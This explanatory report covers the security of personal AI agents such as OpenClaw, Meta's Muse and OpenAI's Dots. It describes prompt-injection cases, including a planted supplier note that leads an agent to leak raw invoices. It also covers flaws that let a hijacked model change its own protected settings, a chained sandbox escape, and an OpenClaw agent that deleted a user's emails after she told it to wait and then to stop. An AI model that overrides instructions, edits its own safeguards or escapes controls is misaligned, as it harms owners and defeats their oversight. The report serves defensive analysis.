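OpenAI and Meta sell assistants that people can use without installing a harness or choosing a model. OpenAI introduced **Dots** in September 2026 as part of ChatGPT. A Dot can browse the web, send email and buy things, depending on which accounts the user connects, and it can start work without a new request. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes an example in which a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. The Dot checks the shop's price-matching policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

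Users in the United States approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, according to Keverenge (2026), *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. Approval of actions in email and other connected apps probably depends mostly on ChatGPT's general permission settings. ChatGPT may show a card that describes the proposed action and lets the user decline it or allow it once, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. Two people with Dots, or one person with two connected accounts, may therefore see different approval requests.

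OpenAI also plans to give Dots their own email addresses so that users can copy them into email conversations. This might give strangers a new way to send text to a Dot.

OpenAI can change the model behind a Dot without the user doing anything. Since November, it has sent different tasks to different models to save computing power. OpenAI reports that one of its newer models, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. It measured this with LifeVal, its own test of errands such as booking classes and ordering groceries. This result is weak evidence about safety, because a model that does errands cheaply and well may still be worse at ignoring hostile instructions.

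**Muse**, which Meta launched in the same month, runs in Meta's cloud. Each user has a separate virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) that holds the agent and the user's data and logins. Users decide how much access Muse has to each connected app, such as whether it can only read their email or can also send it (Meta, 2026). Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them, and a second agent called Sentinel checks whatever Muse tries to send to the internet.

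Muse asks the user before sending an email or making a purchase, and it shows a record of what it has done and plans to do. It can carry out lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised without asking again, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). These rules are stricter than OpenClaw's default, which does not require approval for outgoing messages. However, it is unclear which tasks count as lower-risk, and sharing the wrong detail on a web form could do as much harm as sending an email.

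The descriptions of most of these protections come from Meta itself. Meta expects its safety systems to make mistakes rarer and less damaging, but concedes that Muse "can and will still make mistakes", as quoted in Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, the security expert Hed Kovetz argues that the companies rushed these products out without enough security, and he won't give Muse or Dots access to his email or bank details. Neither his judgement nor the companies' assurances are a test of either product.

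More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts with Muse in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Some may have tried it once and left, so the number of regular users could be much lower. Forlini's report on the wider release of Dots, OpenAI's assistant, doesn't include a user count.

An assistant's name may not identify every company behind it. Microsoft uses technology from Anthropic's **Cowork** in its own Copilot assistant, according to The AI Economy, so a Copilot user may depend on Anthropic's engineering while dealing only with Microsoft.

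A company that runs the whole service can install a fix for everyone at once, which the makers of bundled OpenClaw products can't do. But users also have to accept the company's other changes and have less control over their data. Users can opt out of having Meta train its models on their conversations with Muse. Meta also promises a version that encrypts the virtual machine with a key only the user holds, so that "not even Meta can access it", which implies that Meta can technically access the virtual machine in the current version.

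How these companies make money may matter as much as their technology. OpenClaw's developers make this argument against Nous, which has investors to repay, and advise people to "pick the incentive you want pointed at you". The argument applies at least as well to Muse, which is free for most uses. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. Meta says it keeps Muse conversations away from its advertising systems, but that promise doesn't cover which sellers Muse chooses. When someone asks Muse to find the cheapest flight, Meta may earn money from one seller and not from another. Asking the user to approve the purchase wouldn't reveal a cheaper flight that Muse had left out.

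## What may the assistant do, and when must it ask?

The decision by OpenClaw's developers to let it run commands without asking depends on an assumption about who gives the assistant its orders.

### One gateway, one circle of trust

OpenClaw's developers first wrote their security guidance for one trusted person per gateway. The current version also covers a team whose members trust each other, and it supports group chats within that team. In both versions, anyone allowed to message the assistant can steer all its tools. OpenClaw gives the example of a company's Slack workspace, where any permitted colleague could get a shared assistant to run commands or send out sensitive files.

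By default, everyone's direct messages go into a single conversation, according to OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists*. If the owner lets their partner text the assistant, the partner might get an answer that draws on something the owner wrote an hour earlier. The owner can give each sender a separate conversation, which helps with privacy but leaves the partner with the same tools.

People who don't trust each other need separate gateways with separate credentials, and the developers also recommend separate computers or user accounts. This is sensible, but trust can change. If a couple splits up, the former partner stays on the list of permitted senders until somebody removes them.

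### The order of the controls

OpenClaw's developers advise owners to decide first who can talk to the assistant and then where it can act. They advise owners to consider the model last and to assume that someone can manipulate it.

By default, a stranger gets a pairing code that expires after an hour. Stricter settings block unknown senders or turn off direct messages, while an "open" setting admits everyone. These rules control who can set the assistant to work, but it may still read text from other people. For example, if a permitted sender replies to a stranger's message in a group, the harness by default also passes the quoted text to the model.

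The owner also decides which tools the assistant has. If the owner denies a tool, the assistant can't use it, whatever the other settings allow. However, OpenClaw's *Policy as code* notes that these rules filter tools by name, not by effect, so the assistant can still use the shell to get around them. For assistants that handle untrusted content, OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* recommends denying the tools that read the gateway's settings, create scheduled jobs, and start or message other agent sessions.

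Approvals cover commands that run on the owner's machine. An owner who turns them on can require approval for every command or only for those not on an allowlist. Each approval applies to an exact command in a particular folder and, where possible, to the contents of the script it runs. If any of these change before the command starts, the harness refuses to run it, which makes it hard to swap a harmless command for a harmful one after the owner has agreed. By default, the harness also refuses if a command needs approval and it can't reach anyone to ask. Approvals don't cover messages the assistant sends with its built-in messaging tool, because sending them doesn't run a command on the owner's machine.

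The last control is the text in the model's prompt, which is only advisory.

### The default is not to ask

By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the host with no allowlist and no prompts. The current edition of its *Exec approvals* still describes this default, which an older edition called "YOLO".

The developers say they chose it as the default for trusted personal assistants, and they advise owners to tighten it only if the threats that worry them call for approvals or an allowlist. This makes sense if only the owner can influence the assistant, since the owner could run the same commands, but much less sense if the assistant reads email, because strangers' text then reaches the model too. The developers' own advice to assume a manipulated model is an argument for a stricter default.

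A newer security overview from OpenClaw calls the software's defaults "conservative". That is fair for network access and direct messages from strangers, but commands can run without approval, which the overview doesn't list among its exceptions. Other companies have set different defaults. Kilo's *Exec Approvals*, for example, describes a version of OpenClaw that blocks all host commands until the customer sets up an allowlist.

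Owners can now set permissions for a single session too. OpenClaw's *Session permission modes* describes four modes:

| Mode | Files the assistant can use | Who reviews commands outside the allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Reads files in the session's folder | Nobody, because the harness blocks all commands |
| Ask me | Reads and writes files in the session's folder | A person |
| Auto-review | Reads and writes files in the session's folder | A language model, which can allow, refuse or ask a person |
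| Full access | Any file | Nobody |

A session without a mode inherits the general settings, so the new modes don't change the default. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* recommends automatic review for coding agents that need access to the host, but owners have to turn it on.

### Why approving commands is hard

An interpreter is a program that runs other programs written in a language such as Python. If an owner permits the Python interpreter so that the assistant can add up expenses, the same rule may permit any Python program, including one that deletes the expense records.

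Filters that look for dangerous commands have a similar weakness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, lost or leaked files, or could have done so. In 52 of them, a filter checked the text of a command but missed its effect. For example, a filter might block the usual command for deleting a file but let through a Python script that deletes the same file. These reports show how things go wrong but not how often, because people rarely file a report when nothing happens.

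OpenClaw has an option to require approval when the assistant passes code directly to an interpreter on the command line, but it is off by default. Owners can also limit a rule to one named script. The "always allow" button now covers only the same command in the same folder.

Many programmers have chosen much broader rules for Claude Code. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a permission prompt, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent.

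People also stop reading the prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who receives five requests with one who is on their three-hundredth. The busier reviewer has more chances to object but is more likely to approve a harmful command out of habit.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

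The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The fall from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect which testers got that far, since people who click quickly see more prompts. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts with an automatic check. Even so, 13.6% is so low that owners shouldn't count on noticing one bad command among dozens of ordinary ones.

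A tired user's approvals can also have lasting effects. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" options silently widen what an agent may do. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just be worn out.

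Even a user who reads each approval request carefully sees only the agent's next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A hostile note in a supplier's file leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has already approved this recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the report contains the raw invoices.

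Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the harmful requests, while those who saw the user's original restriction and a statement of the combined effect of the agent's steps approved 24%. A plain log of the steps lowered the rate to 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from having the information. The difference between 32.5% and 24% could be due to chance. Showing the restriction and the combined effect also raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds, which would be hard to keep up for dozens of requests a day.

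OpenClaw's approval cards can now include a short summary of an action's consequences, such as how many people will receive an email and whether they are outsiders. The summary appears only if the software component requesting approval supplies it.

### The case for isolation instead

Some developers think approval prompts do more harm than good because they give owners false confidence. An owner who has clicked "allow" forty times may believe that someone is checking the assistant's work. Zechner made a similar complaint about "security theater". Isolation works even when no one is paying attention, because an assistant in a sandbox without access to the tax folder can't read or change it.

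OpenClaw's developers partly agree. They describe approvals as a way to reduce accidents, and recommend sandboxes and separate machines where owners need a strong boundary.

This argument is convincing for files and programs but weaker for an inbox. The assistant needs the mailbox to do its job, and a sandbox that contains the mailbox login can't block only the replies the owner doesn't want. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because each new ability needs its own configuration. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which a sandbox didn't suit the task. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate work, and repeated requests to rerun commands outside the sandbox pushed users to turn it off.

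Anthropic's solution is to have a model, which doesn't get tired, review the commands. In the study with 1,053 testers, this automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands but let the rest through. Anthropic made it the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026.

Asking a person for approval may work better when the decisions are few and the person understands them. Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may often reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because it is dangerous, but they are at least reading it. An owner can also judge a request to send a particular email to a landlord.

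### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, an OpenClaw assistant deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). Yue had told it to "confirm before acting".

After the arrangement had worked well on a small test inbox, Yue asked the assistant to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her message, which Willison (2026) reproduces, ended with "don't action until I tell you to". The assistant started deleting old mail in bulk anyway. A screenshot shows Yue asking at 6 pm what was going on, then telling it to stop three times in the next three minutes while it kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her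 emails* reports that she ended the deletion by killing all the processes there.

Yue blamed compaction. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a conversation gets too long, the harness replaces the older parts with a summary. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and her instruction to wait was lost in the process. The test inbox was presumably too small to trigger it.

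Yue's own diagnosis is compaction, which can explain the lost instruction but not why the assistant kept going after her new messages telling it to stop. Those messages may have waited in a queue while the assistant worked, or the model may have read them and carried on. The screenshot doesn't show which.

Other users have lost instructions in the same way. Zhong and colleagues counted 28 reports in which an instruction dropped out of a long session, and 38 in which the model ignored one. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it still couldn't follow those that had dropped out of the session.

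A rule in the harness would have survived compaction, because OpenClaw stores its approval settings outside the conversation. If Yue had set the harness to require her approval for each new command, it would have held the first deletion until she responded, regardless of what remained in the model's context.

Such a rule can be too broad, though. Yue's assistant managed her mail through a command-line program. If she had allowlisted the whole program to avoid approving every search, the assistant could also have deleted mail without asking. A login that could read mail but not delete it would have been safer still.

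### The list of protected settings

Rules in the harness protect the owner only if the assistant can't change them. Before version 2026.3.28, an OpenClaw assistant could silently turn off command approval by editing a setting, according to the GitLab Advisory Database's *Agentic Consent Bypass* (2026).

OpenClaw let the assistant change its own configuration through a tool, also called "gateway", that was reserved for the owner's use. The developers kept a denylist of sensitive settings that the assistant was not allowed to change. GitHub Advisory Database's *Agent gateway config mutations could change protected operator settings* (2026) reports that the denylist missed some settings, including ones for the sandbox, add-ons and login checks. In response, the developers protected more settings in version 2026.4.20.

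The list was still incomplete because the developers maintained it by hand and OpenClaw had gained settings faster than they added them. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), advisory GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr from May 2026, a hijacked model could change the owner's policies and how OpenClaw ran commands, connected to networks and passed on credentials. These changes could survive a restart. An attacker would first have had to mislead a model with access to the owner-only tool, and the advisory doesn't mention any real attack.

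The developers rated the flaw high severity. They normally don't count prompt injection alone as a vulnerability, but this check was the explicit boundary between the model and the owner's settings, and a hijacked model could get past it.

Version 2026.4.23 replaced the denylist with an allowlist. The harness then let the assistant change only a few settings for prompts, models and when it should respond to mentions in group chats. An allowlist is safer because developers will sometimes forget to list a setting, and the assistant can't change that setting as it could under a denylist. The owner may have to change it personally.

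OpenClaw has since changed the design again, so that the gateway tool can no longer edit settings and the assistant requests changes through a separate tool. In a restricted session, a person must approve the exact change with a button or a special command. Typing "yes" in the chat doesn't count, so approval no longer depends on how the model interprets a message.

With full access, however, the assistant can make permitted changes, which can include installing add-ons, without asking. It still can't approve an increase in its own permissions. OpenClaw treats its ordinary default as full access when commands already run unrestricted on the host, so owners who keep that default may have less protection than the April allowlist gave them. They can require approval for these changes with a single setting.

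Even with that setting, an assistant that can run any shell command can probably edit OpenClaw's configuration files directly, because they are stored on the same computer.

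## What does a sandbox protect, and what does it leave open?

A sandbox can keep an assistant from reaching its own settings files and the owner's photos, tax records and saved passwords. How much it protects depends on where its boundary is and what the owner lets through.

### Five levels of isolation

At the weakest level of sandboxing, the harness refuses requests to open or change files outside a chosen folder. OpenClaw has an optional setting like this, but it covers only the tools for reading and editing files. An assistant with shell access can still open files outside the folder with a command, so OpenClaw's hardened sample settings block commands as well.

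When the assistant runs under a separate user account, the operating system enforces the limits on it and every program it starts. The assistant can't open the owner's private documents if the owner has set the file permissions correctly.

A program in a container can access only the folders that someone has attached. Containers share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which leaves fewer ways to escape. Meta gives each Muse user a virtual machine. A separate computer, such as a Mac mini bought for the purpose, shares no disk or processor with the owner's laptop.

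| Level | Files a misdirected assistant could still read or change | Where it could still send data |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted folder | That folder, plus the rest of the owner's files if it has the shell | Anywhere |
| Separate user account | Its own files and any the owner shares | Anywhere |
| Container | The attached folders | Anywhere the container's network rules allow |
| Virtual machine | Everything inside the machine, plus any shared folders | Anywhere the machine's network rules allow |
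| Separate computer | Everything on that computer | Anywhere, possibly including other devices in the home |

The order assumes sensible settings. A virtual machine with the owner's whole home folder attached protects less than a container with an empty one.

At every level, the assistant can also use the accounts the owner has connected. An assistant on its own Mac mini can't read the tax folder on the owner's laptop, but it can read the copy the owner emailed to an accountant. Summer Yue's assistant also ran on a Mac mini, and that didn't protect her inbox.

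### OpenClaw's optional sandbox

OpenClaw's sandbox is still off by default in version 2.0, according to TechSpot's *OpenClaw 2.0 lands with an easier setup and a rebuilt browser app*.

According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, when the owner turns the sandbox on, the harness sends commands and file operations to a container, normally run by Docker, a widely used container program. By default, the container has no network connection or access to the assistant's usual working folder, and it uses a separate folder instead.

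The gateway runs on the host, outside the sandbox. Plugins are add-ons that run as part of the gateway, so the sandbox doesn't restrict a malicious one. The sandbox also doesn't cover the browser, which has a separate, optional one. Owners can use a setting called "elevated" to let chosen senders run commands outside the container.

OpenClaw's "non-main" sandbox mode, which is easy to misread, puts group chats and other side conversations in the sandbox but runs the main conversation on the host. If the owner uses the main conversation to ask for help with the inbox, the assistant reads strangers' emails and runs commands outside the sandbox.

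OpenClaw's developers call the sandbox "not a perfect security boundary", but say it limits the damage "when the model does something dumb". They have practical reasons for leaving it off. The owner has to install Docker and build the image that the container starts from. The standard image lacks Node, which some skills need. Skills that download software fail without a network, and the owner has to pass in any keys a skill uses. A newcomer may well give up if their first few requests fail for reasons like these.

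OpenClaw's announcement of version 2.0 argues for broad access with two examples. In the first, the assistant watches one inbox for school emails and sends a Telegram message when homework is due. In the second, the owner's brother asks by iMessage which iPad the owner bought for their father. The assistant finds the receipt in the owner's email and answers him, which it can do only because it has access to both the email and the messages.

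Steinberger wrote on OpenClaw's blog in April 2026 that ordinary users had already lost some features to security work, mostly to counter threats that arise when several people share an assistant. He advises groups and companies to turn on sandboxing. This advice fits OpenClaw's assumption that each assistant serves one trusted person, but an assistant's only user still gets email from strangers.

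In the same post, Steinberger criticises *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He objects that the researchers disabled guardrails, allowed broad shell access and used no sandbox, then wrote as if these were the default settings. His complaint about the guardrails is reasonable, but OpenClaw does allow unrestricted commands and run without a sandbox by default.

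Version 2.0 improved some of the protections around the sandbox. Pogorelec (2026), in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, reports that the installer now stops if a network setup would expose OpenClaw without a login. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, sandboxes now recheck the folder they depend on, so a permission for one folder doesn't carry over to another. The release also introduced shared sessions, in which several people work with one assistant, but the developers warn that the sharing controls are not a security boundary.

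### Where OpenClaw keeps its keys

OpenClaw stores logins for messaging services and models in files on the host, alongside transcripts of past conversations. The project tells owners to assume that anything in OpenClaw's data folder may contain secrets.

Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* criticises OpenClaw for keeping every API key in one unencrypted file that every skill can read. Auth0 sells login technology, and OpenClaw has since spread its keys over several files, but the main complaint still applied in the spring. OpenClaw's *Secrets Management* (2026) describes an alternative, secret references, in which the settings point to a key stored elsewhere and OpenClaw loads the key into memory at startup. These references are optional, and "plaintext still works".

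An encrypted disk protects the keys if a thief takes the laptop, and OpenClaw recommends one, but encryption helps less against a hijacked assistant. The gateway has to read the keys to use them. In a default installation, the assistant's commands run with the same rights as the gateway, so a hijacked assistant can probably read whatever the gateway can. Auth0 also says encryption isn't the fix.

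Running the commands somewhere that doesn't contain the keys helps more, and the sandbox does this to a useful degree. Commands in the container don't receive the host's environment variables (named values where programs often keep keys), and OpenClaw won't attach the host's usual credential folders.

Version 2.0 also masks requests for credentials, which keeps passwords out of the chat history and the text the model reads, according to TechSpot. An owner who types a password into an ordinary chat message sends it to the model company and leaves a copy in the transcript. To start faster, however, the new browser app keeps an unencrypted snapshot of the conversation in the browser's profile, as Pogorelec points out. On a shared computer, other people may be able to read it.

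### Putting the whole agent inside

OpenClaw's sandbox confines the tools but not the program that directs them. Some other products put the agent itself inside the sandbox. NanoClaw, the small program that Karpathy praised, runs its agents in containers by default, so a new owner doesn't have to turn sandboxing on. The agent can still use any folder or login that the owner attaches to the container.

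NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside OpenShell, a sandbox for agents. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes controls on four layers: the network, files, processes, and the agent's requests to language models. According to NVIDIA, a supervisor program inside each sandbox starts the agent with reduced rights and enforces the rules. The file limits can't change after the sandbox is created, but the owner can change the network rules while it runs.

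OpenShell blocks all outgoing connections until the owner allows some. Each rule names a destination, a port and the program that may connect, so an owner can let the mail program reach the mail server without letting every script do the same. NVIDIA warns that the agent can leak files, credentials or conversations to any permitted destination.

NemoClaw also keeps the language model's key away from the agent. According to NVIDIA, the agent uses a placeholder, and OpenShell replaces it with the real key at the sandbox boundary. Keys for other services may get less protection. NVIDIA says in a promotional description of OpenShell that a GitHub key enters the sandbox if the owner attaches GitHub to it. A hijacked agent could presumably read that key, though not the keys of services the owner hasn't attached.

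All of this comes from NVIDIA's own documents, which describe the design but contain no tests of it. The design is stricter than OpenClaw's default in nearly every respect, but it takes more work to use. Docker had a small problem of this kind when it ran all of OpenClaw in one of its own sandboxes. OpenClaw ignored the standard settings for sending traffic through the sandbox's checkpoint, so Docker had to write a 20-line program to connect the two.

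OpenClaw's owners can use OpenShell without NemoClaw, as a replacement for Docker, but then only the tools run inside the sandbox. In the default "mirror" mode, OpenClaw copies the working folder into the sandbox before each command and copies the result back to the host afterwards, so a command that ruins the folder in the sandbox also ruins it on the host.

### Claw Chain

In April 2026, the data-security company Cyera reported four flaws to OpenClaw's developers, who released fixes on 23 April. Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) describes how an attacker could combine the flaws.

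Two of the flaws let an attacker cross the boundary between an OpenShell sandbox and the host's files. OpenClaw checked that a file was in the permitted area and used it a moment later, and an attacker could exploit the gap between the two steps. One flaw allowed writing outside the sandbox (CVE-2026-44112, severity 9.6 out of 10) and the other allowed reading (CVE-2026-44113, 7.7). The third was in the check on commands, which could approve a command that revealed keys held in environment variables (CVE-2026-44115, 8.8). The fourth let a program on the same machine that already had a valid access token gain the owner's powers, because OpenClaw did not verify that the program was acting for the owner (CVE-2026-44118, 7.8).

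Together, the OpenClaw flaws could let an attacker steal keys, take control of the assistant and make lasting changes to the host. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Claw Chain’ OpenClaw Flaws Allow Sandbox Escape, Backdoor Delivery*, the attacker first had to get code running inside the sandbox. An attacker could do this with a malicious plugin or a prompt injection.

Cyera cites two counts of OpenClaw servers visible on the public internet, about 65,000 from one search service and 180,000 from another. Neither count measures how many people were at risk from the whole chain, because many of those servers may already have had the fixes and Cyera doesn't estimate how many used OpenShell. The two file flaws mattered most for owners who had set up a sandbox. They gave an attacker little on a machine with the default settings, where commands could already reach the host's files.

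Cyera, which sells data protection products, doesn't describe any real attack that used the chain. It advises owners to install the fixes and replace every key that OpenClaw could reach, because an attacker could still use a key copied before the update.

### The dentist appointment in a perfect sandbox

Suppose a sandbox has no flaws. The assistant runs in a virtual machine without the owner's files, and the network rules allow connections only to the model, the calendar and the mail service. The assistant has a valid login to the owner's mailbox because it needs one to write to the clinic.

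A sandbox can work as designed and still let the assistant make a harmful mistake. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to move a dentist appointment. It finds two confirmations, picks the one for the owner's child by mistake, and emails the clinic to give up that slot. The connection went to a permitted server with a valid login, and nothing outside the virtual machine changed except the child's appointment. The correct email would have used the same server and login, so a rule about connections could not have blocked the wrong email while allowing the correct one.

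A hijacked assistant could forward emails from the owner's bank to a stranger. The network allowlist wouldn't stop it, because the assistant connects only to the owner's mail service, which is on the list. The mail service then delivers the emails.

Cutting off a sandbox's network access may not stop the assistant from sending messages, because OpenClaw's gateway sends chat messages from the host, outside the sandbox. For example, OpenClaw's sample settings for a public-facing assistant run every session in a sandbox and block access to files, commands and the browser, but they still allow WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack.

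### Giving the assistant less access

The owner has to limit what the login allows in order to limit what an assistant can do in an account. Many services can issue an access token, a code that lets a program do certain things in an account without the password. The owner can cancel one token without affecting the others. Auth0 favours this kind of delegated access over encrypting the stored keys.

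With a token that can only read mail, the assistant could find the clinic's confirmation and suggest a reply, but the owner would have to send it. That takes the owner perhaps a minute per email and rules out replies while the owner is asleep. A read-only token doesn't keep the mail private, since the assistant could still leak what it reads through another channel. The owner also can't restrict access in ways the service doesn't support. If a clinic's booking site offers only a full login, for example, the owner can't limit the assistant to moving one appointment.

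Separate accounts add further protection. OpenClaw suggests giving the assistant its own phone number and a separate browser profile without the owner's logins or password manager. An owner could also give the assistant its own email address and forward only the messages it needs, so that an intruder would find only those messages and not the rest of the owner's email.

This is probably the safest way to handle email, but it gives up much of what people want from an assistant. A clinic may refuse to move a patient's appointment if the request comes from an address it doesn't recognise. The assistant also couldn't find the iPad receipt unless the owner had found and forwarded it first.

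Network allowlists suit an assistant with a fixed job. An assistant that watches for school emails, for example, needs access to little beyond a mailbox, Telegram and a model. Allowlists work poorly for open-ended errands such as comparing flights, because nobody can list in advance every site that might be useful. NVIDIA's NemoClaw can ask a person to approve new connections, but a busy day of browsing could produce so many requests that people stop reading them.

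Owners can also keep keys where the model can't read them, as NemoClaw does with the model key. Version 2.0 of OpenClaw can get credentials through the password manager 1Password. In a similar feature for Anthropic's Claude, 1Password shows the owner which logins the agent requests and releases only the approved ones, for use in that session alone.

Hiding a key makes it much harder to steal, but the assistant can still misuse the account the key opens. A hijacked assistant can use a hidden key only while the assistant is running and connected, whereas a thief can use a copied key from anywhere until someone cancels it. Hiding keys also requires some extra setup and causes more interruptions. For example, if each session needs the owner's consent, a job scheduled for 5 am has to wait until the owner wakes up.

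For the dentist errand, the owner could let the assistant edit the calendar and read and draft emails, but not send them. The assistant might still move the calendar entry for the child's appointment by mistake, but the owner could move it back in seconds. The email giving up the child's slot would appear on the owner's screen as a draft, probably with the child's name in it, so the owner could catch the mistake before sending it.

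## What flaws have been found in the software itself?

Limits on senders, commands and files protect an owner only if the code that enforces them works. An attacker who finds a vulnerability in that code may not need to manipulate the model.

### How developers record a flaw

A security advisory is a notice about a vulnerability, usually from the software's developers. It describes what an attacker could do, which versions are vulnerable and which version fixes the problem. OpenClaw's developers handle their advisories on GitHub, where researchers can report a vulnerability privately before the public hears of it.

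A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies one flaw in an international catalogue, so that people know they are discussing the same one. A score from 0 to 10 estimates the flaw's severity, based on how easily an attacker could use it and how much damage could follow. Scores from 7 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9 or above are critical.

GCVE's *CVE-2026-41335* (2026) describes a flaw that let outsiders learn an installation's version number and the identifiers of its assistants. The flaw affects versions before 2026.3.31 and has a medium severity score of 5.3. The record lists no known attacks. The exposed information does little harm by itself, but it could help an attacker find installations with worse flaws.

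The score doesn't depend on what an owner has connected to the assistant, so it is the same for an assistant that can read bank letters and one that only checks the weather.

### Gateways on the open internet

OpenClaw's gateway has a control page that the owner opens in a browser. If the gateway accepts connections from the internet, anyone who finds its address can load that page. Security companies scan the internet to count the exposed pages they can find.

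Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control" on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. The search would have missed any pages that already used the name OpenClaw.

Another company, SecurityScorecard, found 24,034 instances with a similar search. It then searched for the small claw icon that OpenClaw shows in a browser tab, which raised the count to 40,214, according to its *Beyond the Hype*. These instances were on only 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, so a count of instances can be much higher than a count of machines.

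The figure of more than 135,000 also comes from SecurityScorecard. *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) reported it on 12 February as a sharp jump from counts published the same day. In SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, the company's Jeremy Turner attributes the growth to new users. But the number of installations could hardly have tripled in a day, so much of the jump probably came from the scan reaching more of the internet or a change in what it counted.

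Later comparisons have a similar problem, so it isn't clear whether exposure rose or fell. longform.social describes a fall of roughly 53%, from 135,000 to 63,070 on 31 March, but only the second number comes from Censys. That number is nearly three times Censys's own January count, though Censys may have changed its method between the two counts.

A stranger who can reach an exposed control page may not be able to get past it. Censys found that most of the instances required a token, a secret code like a password. According to HackingPassion, the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found more than 1,800 control pages in an early scan, and eight instances that were completely open, where anyone could run commands. The number of open instances could be higher, because he may not have tested every page.

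SecurityScorecard also linked 53,300 exposed instances to earlier breaches, but only in the sense that the organisation hosting each instance appears in breach records. About 45% of the instances were on Alibaba Cloud, and a past breach somewhere at such a large hosting company is very weak evidence about the security of one customer's assistant.

The two companies disagree about whether OpenClaw's default settings are to blame for the exposure. Censys reports that OpenClaw by default accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, while SecurityScorecard reports that it accepts them from any network. OpenClaw's ready-made Docker configuration accepted connections from other machines, which may explain the disagreement. Someone who used that configuration on a rented server could have exposed the gateway without realising it.

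### One click on a link

CVE-2026-25253 let an attacker steal the token for an OpenClaw user's gateway if the user clicked a link the attacker had prepared. According to SecurityScorecard, the attacker could then take full control of the assistant, even if the gateway accepted connections only from the owner's own computer. Scans would not find such a gateway, but the attack could presumably reach it through the owner's browser, which runs on the same computer.

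The flaw has a severity score of 8.8. OpenClaw's developers fixed it on 29 January in version 2026.1.29, along with a flaw in the Mac app (7.8) and one that let an attacker escape the Docker sandbox (8.8).

Many owners were slow to install the update. In SecurityScorecard's data, 78% of the control pages still had the title Clawdbot or Moltbot. The software was renamed OpenClaw at about the same time as the fix was released, so most of those installations probably lacked the fix. SecurityScorecard also flagged 35.4% of deployments as open to remote takeover, while Infosecurity Magazine puts the vulnerable share at 63%. These figures are hard to reconcile, but even the lowest corresponds to about 15,000 vulnerable instances.

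Severity scores rate each flaw separately, but attackers can combine flaws. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, show that this flaw and two others together formed a route from a model's tool call to running commands on the host. Each was only moderate or high in severity on its own. An owner who installs only updates marked "critical" could therefore miss an important one.

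### 1,309 reports in under four months

Between 10 January and 30 April 2026, OpenClaw's developers received 1,309 vulnerability reports through GitHub, or about 12 a day. They published 535 of them as advisories and closed 746 as invalid. They published a smaller share of the reports marked critical, 14 of 109, and closed the other 95.

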